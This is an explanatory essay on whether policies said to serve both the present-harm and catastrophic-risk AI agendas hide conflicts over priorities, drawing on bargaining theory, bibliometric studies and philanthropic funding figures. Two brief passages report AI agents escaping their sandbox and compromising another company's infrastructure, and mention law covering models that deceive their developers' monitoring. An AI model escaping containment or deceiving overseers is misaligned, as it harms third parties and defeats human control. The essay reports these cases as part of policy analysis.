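# Do win-win framings hide priority conflicts between present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk?

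## Two agendas on AI harm and the claim that one policy can serve both

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) differ on which harms to prioritize. The present-harm agenda prioritizes harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labor abuse and sexual deepfakes. The catastrophic-risk agenda prioritizes the misuse of AI to kill large numbers of people, the loss of human control over AI, and human extinction. Journalists and researchers often call work on present harms "AI ethics" and work on catastrophic risk "AI safety".

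Supporters of both agendas have argued, especially since 2023, that the two camps have little reason to fight because the same laws would reduce both kinds of harm. Critics on both sides reply that two groups can want the same law and still disagree about what it should contain, who should administer it and what inspectors should check first.

### What each agenda is about

Typical present harms include hiring software that ranks women below equally qualified men and image generators that produce sexual pictures of real children. UW Newsroom's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* lists gender and racial discrimination, AI-generated child sexual abuse, and labor exploitation in poorer countries among the "here-and-now" concerns. Cases like these have identifiable victims and often involve a broken law.

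The catastrophic-risk agenda deals mostly with events that have not happened. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names loss of control, misuse and war between great powers as the core risks. Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and people can no longer stop them. Misuse could mean a small group builds a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Advocates argue partly from theory and partly from smaller failures. LawAI, a legal research organization, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious containment failures of AI agents within a few weeks. In one of them, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

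The two agendas have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than any human could wipe out humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast that worry as engineering problems, such as how to supervise a system on tasks that people struggle to check. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good possible, strongly influenced AI safety. AI ethics came out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. These origins still affect how people diagnose a failure. Faced with the biased hiring software, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look at the employer's past hiring and at who decided to buy the tool.

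The main academic venues for the present-harm agenda are two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), and research groups such as the AI Now Institute promote it to governments. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute are among the best-known advocates of the catastrophic-risk agenda. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but some researchers sharply criticized it, saying that it played up speculative risks and ignored damage the industry was already doing.

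### Why "ethics" and "safety" are poor labels

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, recount that exchange and object to labeling one side "ethics" and the other "safety". Whether to protect people in the distant future is an ethical question, so "ethics" cannot belong to one side only. Biased software that leads the police to the wrong person also threatens that person's safety.

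"Near-term" and "long-term" work no better. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used the pair for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The same system can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, an ordinary credit-scoring system in use today might entrench inequality for generations.

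Many people also hold both concerns. Roytburg and Miller classified researchers by the keywords in 6,442 conference papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers matched terms from both fields. That is a low bar, since a single stray keyword can make a researcher "mixed". However, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, so it seems that plenty of researchers touch both subjects but mostly write with colleagues from their own side. Outside universities, McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides. The agendas are therefore best understood as orders of priority, which one person can mix or change, rather than as separate groups of people.

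The order still matters because money, staff and political attention are limited. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) define the divide as a struggle over how to allocate scarce resources among competing concerns about AI.

### Synergy maps and the win-win framing

A synergy map is a table or an argument that sorts policy measures by whether they help both agendas, help one and hinder the other, or affect only one. The small map below covers three measures that come up often. "Model weights" are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

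| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk | Place on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting: companies tell a public body when their AI causes harm | Reveals patterns of discrimination or abuse | Gives early warning of dangerous behavior | Helps both |
| Independent audits: outsiders test a system | Can detect bias | Can detect dangerous abilities | Helps both |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Makes some abusive tools harder to get, but also makes it harder for outside researchers to examine models | Keeps dangerous models away from attackers, since a developer cannot recall a released copy | Disputed; may help one at the other's cost |

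The research literature partly supports the map. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that both work on auditing and weak governance, but for different purposes. Ethics papers audit for bias and examine who is accountable, whereas safety papers develop risk assessments and structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. For models with openly released weights, ethics papers mostly treat governance as a matter of liability and accountability, while safety papers concentrate on misuse.

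The win-win framing is the inference from such a map that the two agendas need not compete, because the same measures serve both. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* makes this inference openly. It explains how three existing proposals (legal liability for AI harms, closer regulatory scrutiny, and human oversight of automated systems) would each help with both bias and future dangers. It then concludes that building consensus around such proposals would help to get them adopted, and so reduce both. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, add incident tracking and independent auditing to the list, and other published proposals for reconciliation follow the same pattern. On the present-harm side, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly argues that work on present concerns would also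 counter longer-term existential risks.

The inference holds only for the comparison between a measure and no measure. If incident reporting helps both agendas, both are better off with it than without it. But a legislature has to pass a particular law, with a list of reportable events, a regulator, a budget and a start date, and these terms determine whom the law serves.

### How two sides can want the same law and still be in conflict

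The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this point in 1991 in *Global Communications and National Power*, a study of how states divided up radio frequencies and telecommunications. In the hardest cases, states agreed on what they wanted to avoid, such as chaos on the airwaves, but disagreed about which of several workable arrangements to adopt. Relative bargaining power mostly decided the outcome. Krasner thought much of his discipline missed this main source of trouble by explaining international agreements as cures for market failure, in which everyone was losing out and better information or institutions could make everyone better off.

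He described this as a dispute over points on the Pareto frontier. An outcome is on the frontier if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. Both parties can gain by moving from a point below the frontier up to it, but moving along it benefits one at the other's expense. In Krasner's view, focusing only on the move up to the frontier hides the power struggle over where on it to land.

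Suppose a legislature is considering a law on AI incident reporting, and a number can express how much each agenda gains. The figures here are invented. With no law, each side gets 0. If the law covers only mass-casualty events, the present-harm side gets 1 and the catastrophic-risk side gets 4, written (1, 4). If it covers only rights violations, the result is (4, 1). Each side gains a little from the other's law because any reporting law creates an office, trains staff and accustoms companies to disclosure.

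| Option (invented figures) | Present-harm agenda | Catastrophic-risk agenda |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting law | 0 | 0 |
| Law listing only mass-casualty events, 10 staff | 1 | 4 |
| Law listing only rights violations, 10 staff | 4 | 1 |
| Law listing both, 10 staff | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Law listing both, 20 staff | 4 | 4 |

A synergy map would correctly label both narrow laws "synergistic", since 1 and 4 are both above 0, but that label doesn't help in choosing between them. Choosing one law over the other moves three points from one agenda to the other. This is a priority conflict, meaning a choice over a limited resource, seat, rule or date in which more for one agenda means less for the other.

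The obvious compromise is to list both kinds of event in the law. If the regulator still has ten staff and they split their time evenly, each side gets 2.5 points. That may be a fair settlement, but each side would still prefer its own narrow law by 1.5 points, and the two would now conflict over how staff spend their time instead of what the law says.

A larger budget can remove the conflict. If ten people are enough to handle one kind of report well, and extra staff would add nothing, a regulator with twenty people could give both sides 4 points, and neither would have any reason to prefer a narrow law. But this would require ten more salaries, and companies would have to pay to file more reports. Whether the broad law is really a win for both sides depends on where the money comes from. If the legislature takes the ten posts from a team that investigates biased hiring software, and that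 team was worth 3 points to the present-harm side, that side's net gain falls to 4 − 3 = 1. The result is (1, 4), the same as under the mass-casualty law.

Shared interest in a law does not guarantee that it will pass, either. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, defines a bargaining problem as a situation in which the parties would all prefer any of several deals to no deal but rank the deals differently. He shows that when the parties expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to hold out for better terms. To illustrate with the invented figures, suppose that the points accrue every year for ten years and that the present-harm side can block the mass-casualty law for one year. If it accepts that law at once, it collects 10 points. If it blocks the law and then wins its own, it collects 4 points a year for nine years, or 36. If it blocks the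 law and then has to give in, it collects 9. Blocking is therefore worthwhile if the chance of winning exceeds 1 in 27. If the points accrued for only two years, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 3. Both sides can reason this way, and both get 0 points for as long as they block each other's law.

Fearon and Krasner wrote about states, so their work applies only partly to AI policy. Advocates of either agenda can't refuse a law the way a government can refuse a treaty. A legislature chooses the terms while companies lobby it, and it may have its own reasons for its choice. Industry's influence is also the best argument for the win-win framing, because if companies are likely to defeat any law, a dispute over terms may leave both sides with nothing.

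The zero for "no law" can also be wrong. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns of a weak federal standard, written to suit the industry, that would displace stronger state laws, and treats such a standard as no better than having no law. Someone who shares that fear might score the mass-casualty law at −1 for the present-harm side, and the law would then no longer count on the map as a measure that helps both sides.

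Actual reporting laws differ along the same lines, though less starkly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. In the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, instead covers stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Discriminatory hiring software can therefore count as an incident in the EU but not in California, while a model that tricks its developer's monitoring before anyone gets hurt can count in California but not in the EU. According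 to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), California's deception clause is the only trigger in either law that doesn't require confirmed harm, apart from a partial exception for fundamental rights in the EU.

Advocates of both agendas could support either law, and many of their disputes concern four choices that remain after they agree to have one. The first is who gets advisory seats when officials draft the list of reportable events. The second is the threshold of computing power, capability, revenue or damage at which a company's duty begins. The third is whose expertise to rely on, because a regulator has to decide how much weight to give a rejected job applicant's complaint relative to a laboratory test of a model's abilities. The fourth is enforcement, which depends on how many inspectors the regulator has, which reports they open first and when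 the duty takes effect.

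## The case for building on common ground

Supporters of common ground accept that some people worry about present harms and others about catastrophic risk, but they argue that these concerns are connected and that the two groups will get more out of governments by working together. The argument predates the disputes of 2023. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that as long as the field built AI for its own sake, people worried about short-term effects and people worried about long-term ones would both face an uphill battle. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. In October 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and their co-authors wrote in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that dealing with ongoing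 harms and anticipating new ones was "not a question of either/or", since the two often share mechanisms and solutions. The paper covers both large-scale social harms and an irreversible loss of control over AI.

### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on the reason

Stix and Maas (2021) developed the argument most fully in *Bridging the Gap*, using the concept of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law. In such an agreement, the parties agree on an action without agreeing on why they should take it. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which people with very different moral views could endorse because they did not have to agree on where rights come from.

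Stix and Maas recommended such agreements only when the parties share an urgent practical problem and their underlying disagreement looks intractable, either because nobody will settle it soon or because the parties lack the time to argue it out. They thought AI policy met both conditions. The field was young enough for researchers to influence which problems governments took up, but Stix and Maas expected it to become harder to change as officials and companies settled on particular ways of describing AI. Officials might also see researchers who quarreled in public as rival interest groups instead of a community of experts.

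Some historical cases support building on common ground. In 2003, a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left nanotechnology research caricatured as two irreconcilable camps, and Stix and Maas think the field lost a chance to influence policy. By contrast, the technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed with one another, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 ABM Treaty. These are a few selected cases, and many other factors affected their outcomes. The missile scientists also had the advantage of all opposing the same weapon, while AI coalitions often lack a shared target.

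For AI, Stix and Maas propose four areas in which people could cooperate for different reasons: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities manipulate what people see and believe. Someone worried about present harms might want to restrict the last of these because companies already profit from surveillance. Someone worried about the distant future might fear that one generation will use such tools to make its own values permanent.

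Stix and Maas acknowledge several drawbacks. An agreement that leaves out the parties' reasons can break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It is also a stopgap, and two groups that rush to agree on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer a different policy. Recommending an agreement presupposes that the problem is urgent and the disagreement intractable, which some people dispute. Finally, a careless agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as responsible development, instead of a specific policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, since the parties stop discussing their differences and get no usable policy.

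Most synergy maps fail the test set by that last warning. "Independent audits" is closer to a principle than to a policy until someone decides what auditors will test. An incompletely theorized agreement lets each side keep its own reasons, but those reasons affect what each side wants auditors to examine. A supporter concerned about biased hiring software will want auditors to see data on real applicants, while one concerned about biological weapons will want them to test models before release.

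### Putting both kinds of harm on one list

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest borrowing from corporate risk management instead. Companies routinely use a risk matrix, a chart that plots each risk by likelihood and impact. In their illustration, human extinction through runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while discrimination has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. An organization can then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. They compare this to a chemical company whose competent executives would work on both the toxic spills it faces this year and the long-term threat to its carbon-heavy business.

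The matrix helps people say exactly what they disagree about. A critic could include extinction in it and still argue for tolerating that risk for now. But the matrix doesn't settle how to divide a budget, especially when one of the probabilities is a guess. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance amounts to 800,000. Either agenda could rank higher, depending on which guess the matrix's makers accept. Executives can make that decision for a company, but nobody has the authority to make it for advocates of both agendas.

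Sætra and Danaher also distinguish the evaluation of a risk from the politics of risk. Some critics think that putting extinction on an official list already gives power to the people who talk about it. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would fill in a matrix, but they see a slim chance of a truce on a few issues, such as algorithm audits and bans on military AI.

### Shared beliefs and borrowed proposals

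Bristow and colleagues put more weight on what the supposed camps already believe. They say people on both sides think that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, that competitive pressure and weak accountability cause harm, and that design flaws built in now will be hard to reverse. They therefore expect that progress on one side will probably be progress on the other. They fear that if people split into two hostile groups, the dispute will become partisan and regulation will stall, as they say happened with climate change and COVID-19.

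Bristow and colleagues acknowledge real differences. The main one is over how likely AI agents are to escape human control, which affects people's views on urgency and funding. Values differ too. The catastrophic-risk agenda tends to be utilitarian, counting everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while the present-harm agenda gives extra weight to people who are already badly off. Their evidence that cooperation can still work includes open letters asking for general-purpose AI to be covered by the EU AI Act, for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, and for protection for outside researchers who test AI models. These requests are good examples of Stix and Maas's specific policies. Bristow and colleagues also suggest that governments can resolve differences over priorities by assigning separate concerns to separate teams. The teams then wouldn't have to fight over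 one agenda, though someone would still have to decide how large each team should be.

The Center for AI Safety tried to write a shared list of proposals in June 2023, shortly after publishing a one-sentence statement that called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority. It took two of its three proposals from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute and the third from the draft EU AI Act.

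AI Now objected that the developers of general-purpose AI could use a standard legal disclaimer to shift liability onto smaller firms that build on their models. The Center agreed, reasoning that holding developers liable would help redress algorithmic bias and also push them to prioritize safety. AI Now wanted regulators to examine models throughout the product cycle, including the training data. The Center expected this to help address bias, unpaid use of copyrighted work, and AI systems that learn the wrong goal. It favored the EU's provisions on human oversight because a person who can overrule a biased decision might also detect and shut down a dangerous system.

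The Center, which focuses on catastrophic risk, took a substantial step toward those focused on present harms by adopting AI Now's proposals. But its reasons for supporting them would lead to different rules. It supported scrutiny of training data partly because this would slow research on AI capabilities. A rule against bias works best if regulators can apply it cheaply to every hiring tool, while a rule meant to slow research has to impose costs on developers of the largest models. Human oversight raises a similar problem, since a clerk who can overturn a loan decision offers little protection against a system that hides what it is doing. The Center also announced that it would soon publish its own recommendations on future harms, so the shared proposals were only part of its program.

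### Concentrated corporate power as a common cause

Some advocates of a broad coalition trace both kinds of harm to a few large companies that decide what AI to build and release, with little outside control. They argue that if AI is crude and overhyped, these companies profit while faulty systems hurt people who have little power to object, and if it is close to surpassing humans, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. The advocates would curb the companies' power in either case, through measures such as competition law, liability and limits on computing power, so the coalition doesn't have to settle how capable AI will become.

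Researchers in both fields share some of this diagnosis. Roytburg and Miller argue that market forces reward capability far more than restraint. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found broad agreement in papers on races between developers that competition undermines safety precautions. The main disagreement in those papers is about whether companies and governments could credibly promise to cooperate.

However, problems with a common cause may still need different remedies. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power may favor releasing model weights to loosen the largest companies' control, while someone who mainly fears biological weapons would keep those weights private. The diagnosis also leaves out harms with other causes. An employer can discriminate with a simple program from a small vendor, and stopping the next giant model wouldn't prevent that.

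Bristow and colleagues point out that talk of extinction can help AI companies by making their products seem powerful, attracting recruits and investors, and drawing attention away from disputes over copyright and surveillance. Some people who focus on present harms want those who focus on catastrophic risk to admit this as a condition of cooperating. A coalition against corporate power may therefore have to argue about its own members' public statements before it can challenge the companies.

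### How separate the two research fields are

If the common ground is as large as its supporters believe, researchers might already be working on it together. To test this, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about other topics. From the remaining 6,442 papers, they mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

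The overall figure of 83.1% for collaborations within one community is higher than the figures for safety authors alone (73.5%) and ethics authors alone (68.2%). These figures are consistent if the calculation covers only ties among single-field authors. Suppose safety authors have 1,000 ties with one another. If these are 73.5% of their ties, they have about 361 with ethics authors. Those same 361 are 31.8% of the ethics authors' ties, so ethics authors have about 773 with one another. Same-field ties then make up 1,773 of 2,134, or 83.1%.

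The overall figure therefore seems to leave out the "mixed" authors, who are about half of the total. The remaining authors do favor co-authors from their own field. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of their ties would have been within one field.

Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism", a word that the linguist Emily Bender rejects as ahistorical. They describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths from one field to the other. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. So most of this dependence on a few people seems to come from the general structure of the network, in which some researchers have far more co-authors than others.

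They also counted how many pairs of authors are within five co-authorship steps of each other. The share was 23.6% for safety–safety pairs, 16.9% for safety–ethics pairs and 15.0% for ethics–ethics pairs. On this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Ethics research seems to consist of many small groups, so the phrase "two communities" fits it less well than it fits safety research.

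### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Co-authorship shows who works together but not how they treat each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. They distinguish four modes of engagement.

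| Mode | Definition | Engagement score | Integration score | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement | Refusing to deal with the substance of the other side's views | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Pursuing separate agendas and acknowledging the other side only in words | Low | High | 72 |
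| Critical bridging | Stating disagreements openly while looking for joint work | High | High | 59 |

They see some use in every mode. Confrontation can expose whose evidence counts as authoritative, and disengagement lets researchers get on with their work. Coexistence can hold a broad coalition together and present a united front to regulators, but it leaves the disagreements unresolved. For example, a coalition might endorse "audits" without discussing what the audits are for. Critical bridging requires more, such as workshops where opponents argue directly, or tests and standards that both fields design together. An incompletely theorized agreement, by contrast, sets the disagreement aside so that the parties can act.

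The model GPT-6 Luna sorted the papers by scoring each from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. A paper gets 1 for engagement if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it mentions that field only in passing, 3 if it discusses the other field's positions and 4 if those positions are its central topic. It gets 1 for integration if it stays within its own field's framing and 4 if it builds a joint method, definition or proposal. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and 95.4% of the 3,536 papers with full text scored low on both, which put them in the disengagement category. Ethics papers were more likely to confront the other field (1.48% against 0.34% of safety papers), and safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields (2.14% against 1.19%).

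Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by themselves scoring all 172 papers that it had first placed in the three rare modes and 100 that it had classed as disengaged. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The lower figures better indicate the model's reliability, because only those scores were independent of its reasoning. The sample of disengaged papers was also small, so each misplaced paper in it would represent about 34 in the whole collection, more than half the number of bridging papers that the study found.

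The definitions and the scores don't quite match, either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, yet a paper on a narrow technical bug gets that label just for not mentioning the other field. Such silence is normal in specialized research and needn't be a sign of hostility. They describe coexistence as an appearance of unity without substantive integration, but a paper needs a high integration score to qualify. The study shows convincingly that very few papers discuss the other field in depth, but not that 95.4% of researchers refuse to engage with it.

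### From shared topics to shared priorities

The best evidence for common ground comes from the same study, which shows that the two fields work on many of the same problems even when they ignore each other. Besides auditing and weak governance, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, missing information about training data, and systems that fail when conditions change. Both fields also study how to find out what people value and make AI systems respect it. Bridging is most common on that last problem, with about 31% of bridging papers dealing with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. But none of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness to attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

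Public oversight is a bigger problem for the win-win view, because it includes auditing and incident reporting, two measures that synergy maps usually mark as helping both sides. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from the safety field discuss oversight, but only one of the 21 from the ethics field does. Another seven ethics papers discuss it while confronting the safety field. These numbers are small, and a language model coded this part of the data without a human check, but they suggest that some ethics researchers who care about oversight don't see safety researchers as partners in it.

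Researchers can share a topic without sharing policy priorities. Of two papers classed under "lack of interpretability", one may help a rejected borrower understand a bank's decision, while the other may look for signs of deception inside a model. An agency that could fund only one laboratory would have to choose between them. A count of the topics researchers study doesn't show what they would give up for more work on those topics. Safeguards can also conflict within a single topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalized groups, and recommend studying such conflicts systematically.

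They also acknowledge a more basic limit. They deliberately set aside goals that may be mutually exclusive or zero-sum, where one side can gain only what the other loses, and concentrated on problems that the fields could bridge. That is a reasonable way to look for joint projects, but their map can't show how much of AI policy is common ground. They could have produced the same list of shared problems even if most of the important choices were zero-sum.

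This is why they warn that bridging might "dilute meaningful AI governance". Suppose one side mainly wants a ban on live facial recognition and the other mainly wants a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Neither demand has an obvious counterpart on the other side. A coalition that looks only for shared problems would drop both and might settle on a reporting rule that each side ranks fifth. Stix and Maas likewise accept that some projects will matter to only one group. To find out how often the agendas conflict, researchers would have to ask people from both fields to divide a fixed budget or choose between two drafts of the same law.

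## Why some advocates on present harms reject the common-ground framing

Some advocates of the present-harm agenda reject the idea of common ground altogether. They argue that the two camps never belonged together, that the catastrophic-risk side is rich enough to dictate the terms of any partnership, and that some of its remedies would make present harms worse. Some of these claims are about what people who work on catastrophic risk believe or intend, while others are about effects and can be true even if everyone involved means well.

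### Whether the two camps were ever one community

In 2023 two journalists asked the linguist Emily Bender about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In a post that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender replied that the term is ahistorical because a schism is a break in something that used to be whole. Bender described one group as making noise about fantasies of all-powerful AI while the other documented harm that automation was already doing.

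The metaphor of a split favors reconciliation because it implies that the two groups were once one community, so reuniting them seems natural and anyone who refuses looks stubborn. But if the groups have separate histories and merely work on the same technology, whoever proposes a partnership has to show what each would gain from it. Roytburg and Miller trace separate origins for the two fields, which mostly supports Bender.

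Bristow and colleagues call the camps "two overlapping communities", and about half of the researchers whom Roytburg and Miller classified matched keywords from both fields. But those papers date from 2020 to 2025, so they are evidence of recent overlap, not of a shared origin. A better reply is that cooperation doesn't require a shared past. The people who endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had never been one community. Bender's word "fantasies" also looks less accurate now. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came nowhere near destroying humanity, but they escaped their developer's control and harmed another company.

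Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, published a more ambitious historical argument in 2024. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, describes their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an account of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres trace that goal to overlapping movements, known by the acronym "TESCREAL", that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions).

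They argue that the values behind these movements come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and similar attitudes therefore remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while the people building them use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. If this is right, much of AI safety is part of the race toward AGI, and present-harm advocates who cooperate with it are helping a project they oppose.

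Gebru and Torres want researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead of AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a research summary with the same title as their paper, Jaiswal (2025) stresses that AGI's applications are "undefined". An engineer can test hiring software on past job applications because its task is known, but nobody can write an equivalent test for a system that is supposed to do anything.

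Gebru and Torres's claim about discriminatory attitudes is about motives, and intellectual ancestry alone can't establish it. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, yet researchers now use their methods to detect discrimination. To show that the attitudes persist, Gebru and Torres would need evidence about the people who work on AI today. Their claim that AGI projects centralize power is about effects, and someone could accept it without accepting anything about eugenics. The charge that people use the language of safety "to evade accountability" could be about motives or effects, since it might mean that they intend to escape scrutiny or only that companies have faced less of it.

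The best reply is that some people who fear catastrophe also want to stop the race and criticize the same ideologies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. These writers seem closer to Gebru and Torres than to the companies on whether anyone should build AGI. They also concede part of the historical argument by agreeing that effective altruism is entangled with the industry.

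### Unequal money and access

Even apart from this history, a present-harm advocate can refuse to cooperate because the partners would be unequal. The argument is that the catastrophic-risk side has far more money and better access to officials, and that a joint campaign lets it claim to speak for everyone and then decide what the campaign asks for. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* describes AI safety less as a concept than as a well-funded, well-connected community that increasingly sets the terms of debate. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarizes research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that this community had become dominant in AI regulation through its research, career advice, online forums, forecasting, prizes and media influence.

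The gap in private funding is large and growing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports AI safety commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, including Coefficient Giving, whose expected totals for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion.

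The nearest equivalent on the other side is Humanity AI, an alliance of ten US foundations including Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year program, with grants starting as early as fall 2025. In May 2026, Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* described the first awards from the alliance's pooled fund.

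| Funder or program | Amount | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field; biosecurity is separate |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026, projected in September | The same categories |
| Thirteen AI safety funders listed by Manifund | About $1.85 billion | 2026, expected as of November 1 | Sum of individual figures, many of them estimates; counts some money twice |
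| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Pooled total, not annual | Alignment research; government, company and charitable money together |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years | Democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor, and security |
| Humanity AI pooled fund | Over $18 million | Announced May 2026 | $8 million in first grants and $10 million for an open call |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organization called Resolution, is 320 times the $500,000 that the AI Now Institute received from Humanity AI's pooled fund.

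These figures don't match the two agendas exactly. Humanity AI pays for work on artists' rights and journalism as well as discrimination, so its total overstates the money for the present-harm agenda as usually understood. But its members also make grants outside the program. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*, for example, includes $2 million for AI Now's work on national security. On the catastrophic-risk side, Manifund's list includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose program also covers AI's effects on young people. Some donors support both agendas. Packard Foundation is a founding partner of Humanity AI, and its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 for scientists' dialogues on AI risk.

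State funding is harder to compare. The UK has its Alignment Project, and Manifund lists a US program, AI Forge, that funds university research on interpreting and controlling AI, with awards of about $1.5 million each. Governments also pay for much of the work on present harms through equality bodies, data protection authorities and consumer agencies, whose budgets rarely show what they spend on AI. The charitable figures may therefore exaggerate the overall gap. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, defends its priorities on related grounds. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it spends less on American democracy than it might because that cause is less neglected.

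Much of the money also depends on the AI industry. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity. Smith cites an estimate that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets, which would yield about $37 billion a year if donors spent 10% annually, though not all of that would go to AI safety. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects that even the older safety donors have fortunes heavily exposed to AI. To limit the conflict of interest, Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that by default it would give away any stakes it acquired by investing in AI companies, so that its policy grants stay independent of those companies' fortunes. That rule doesn't cover the wealth of the people who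 may give through it.

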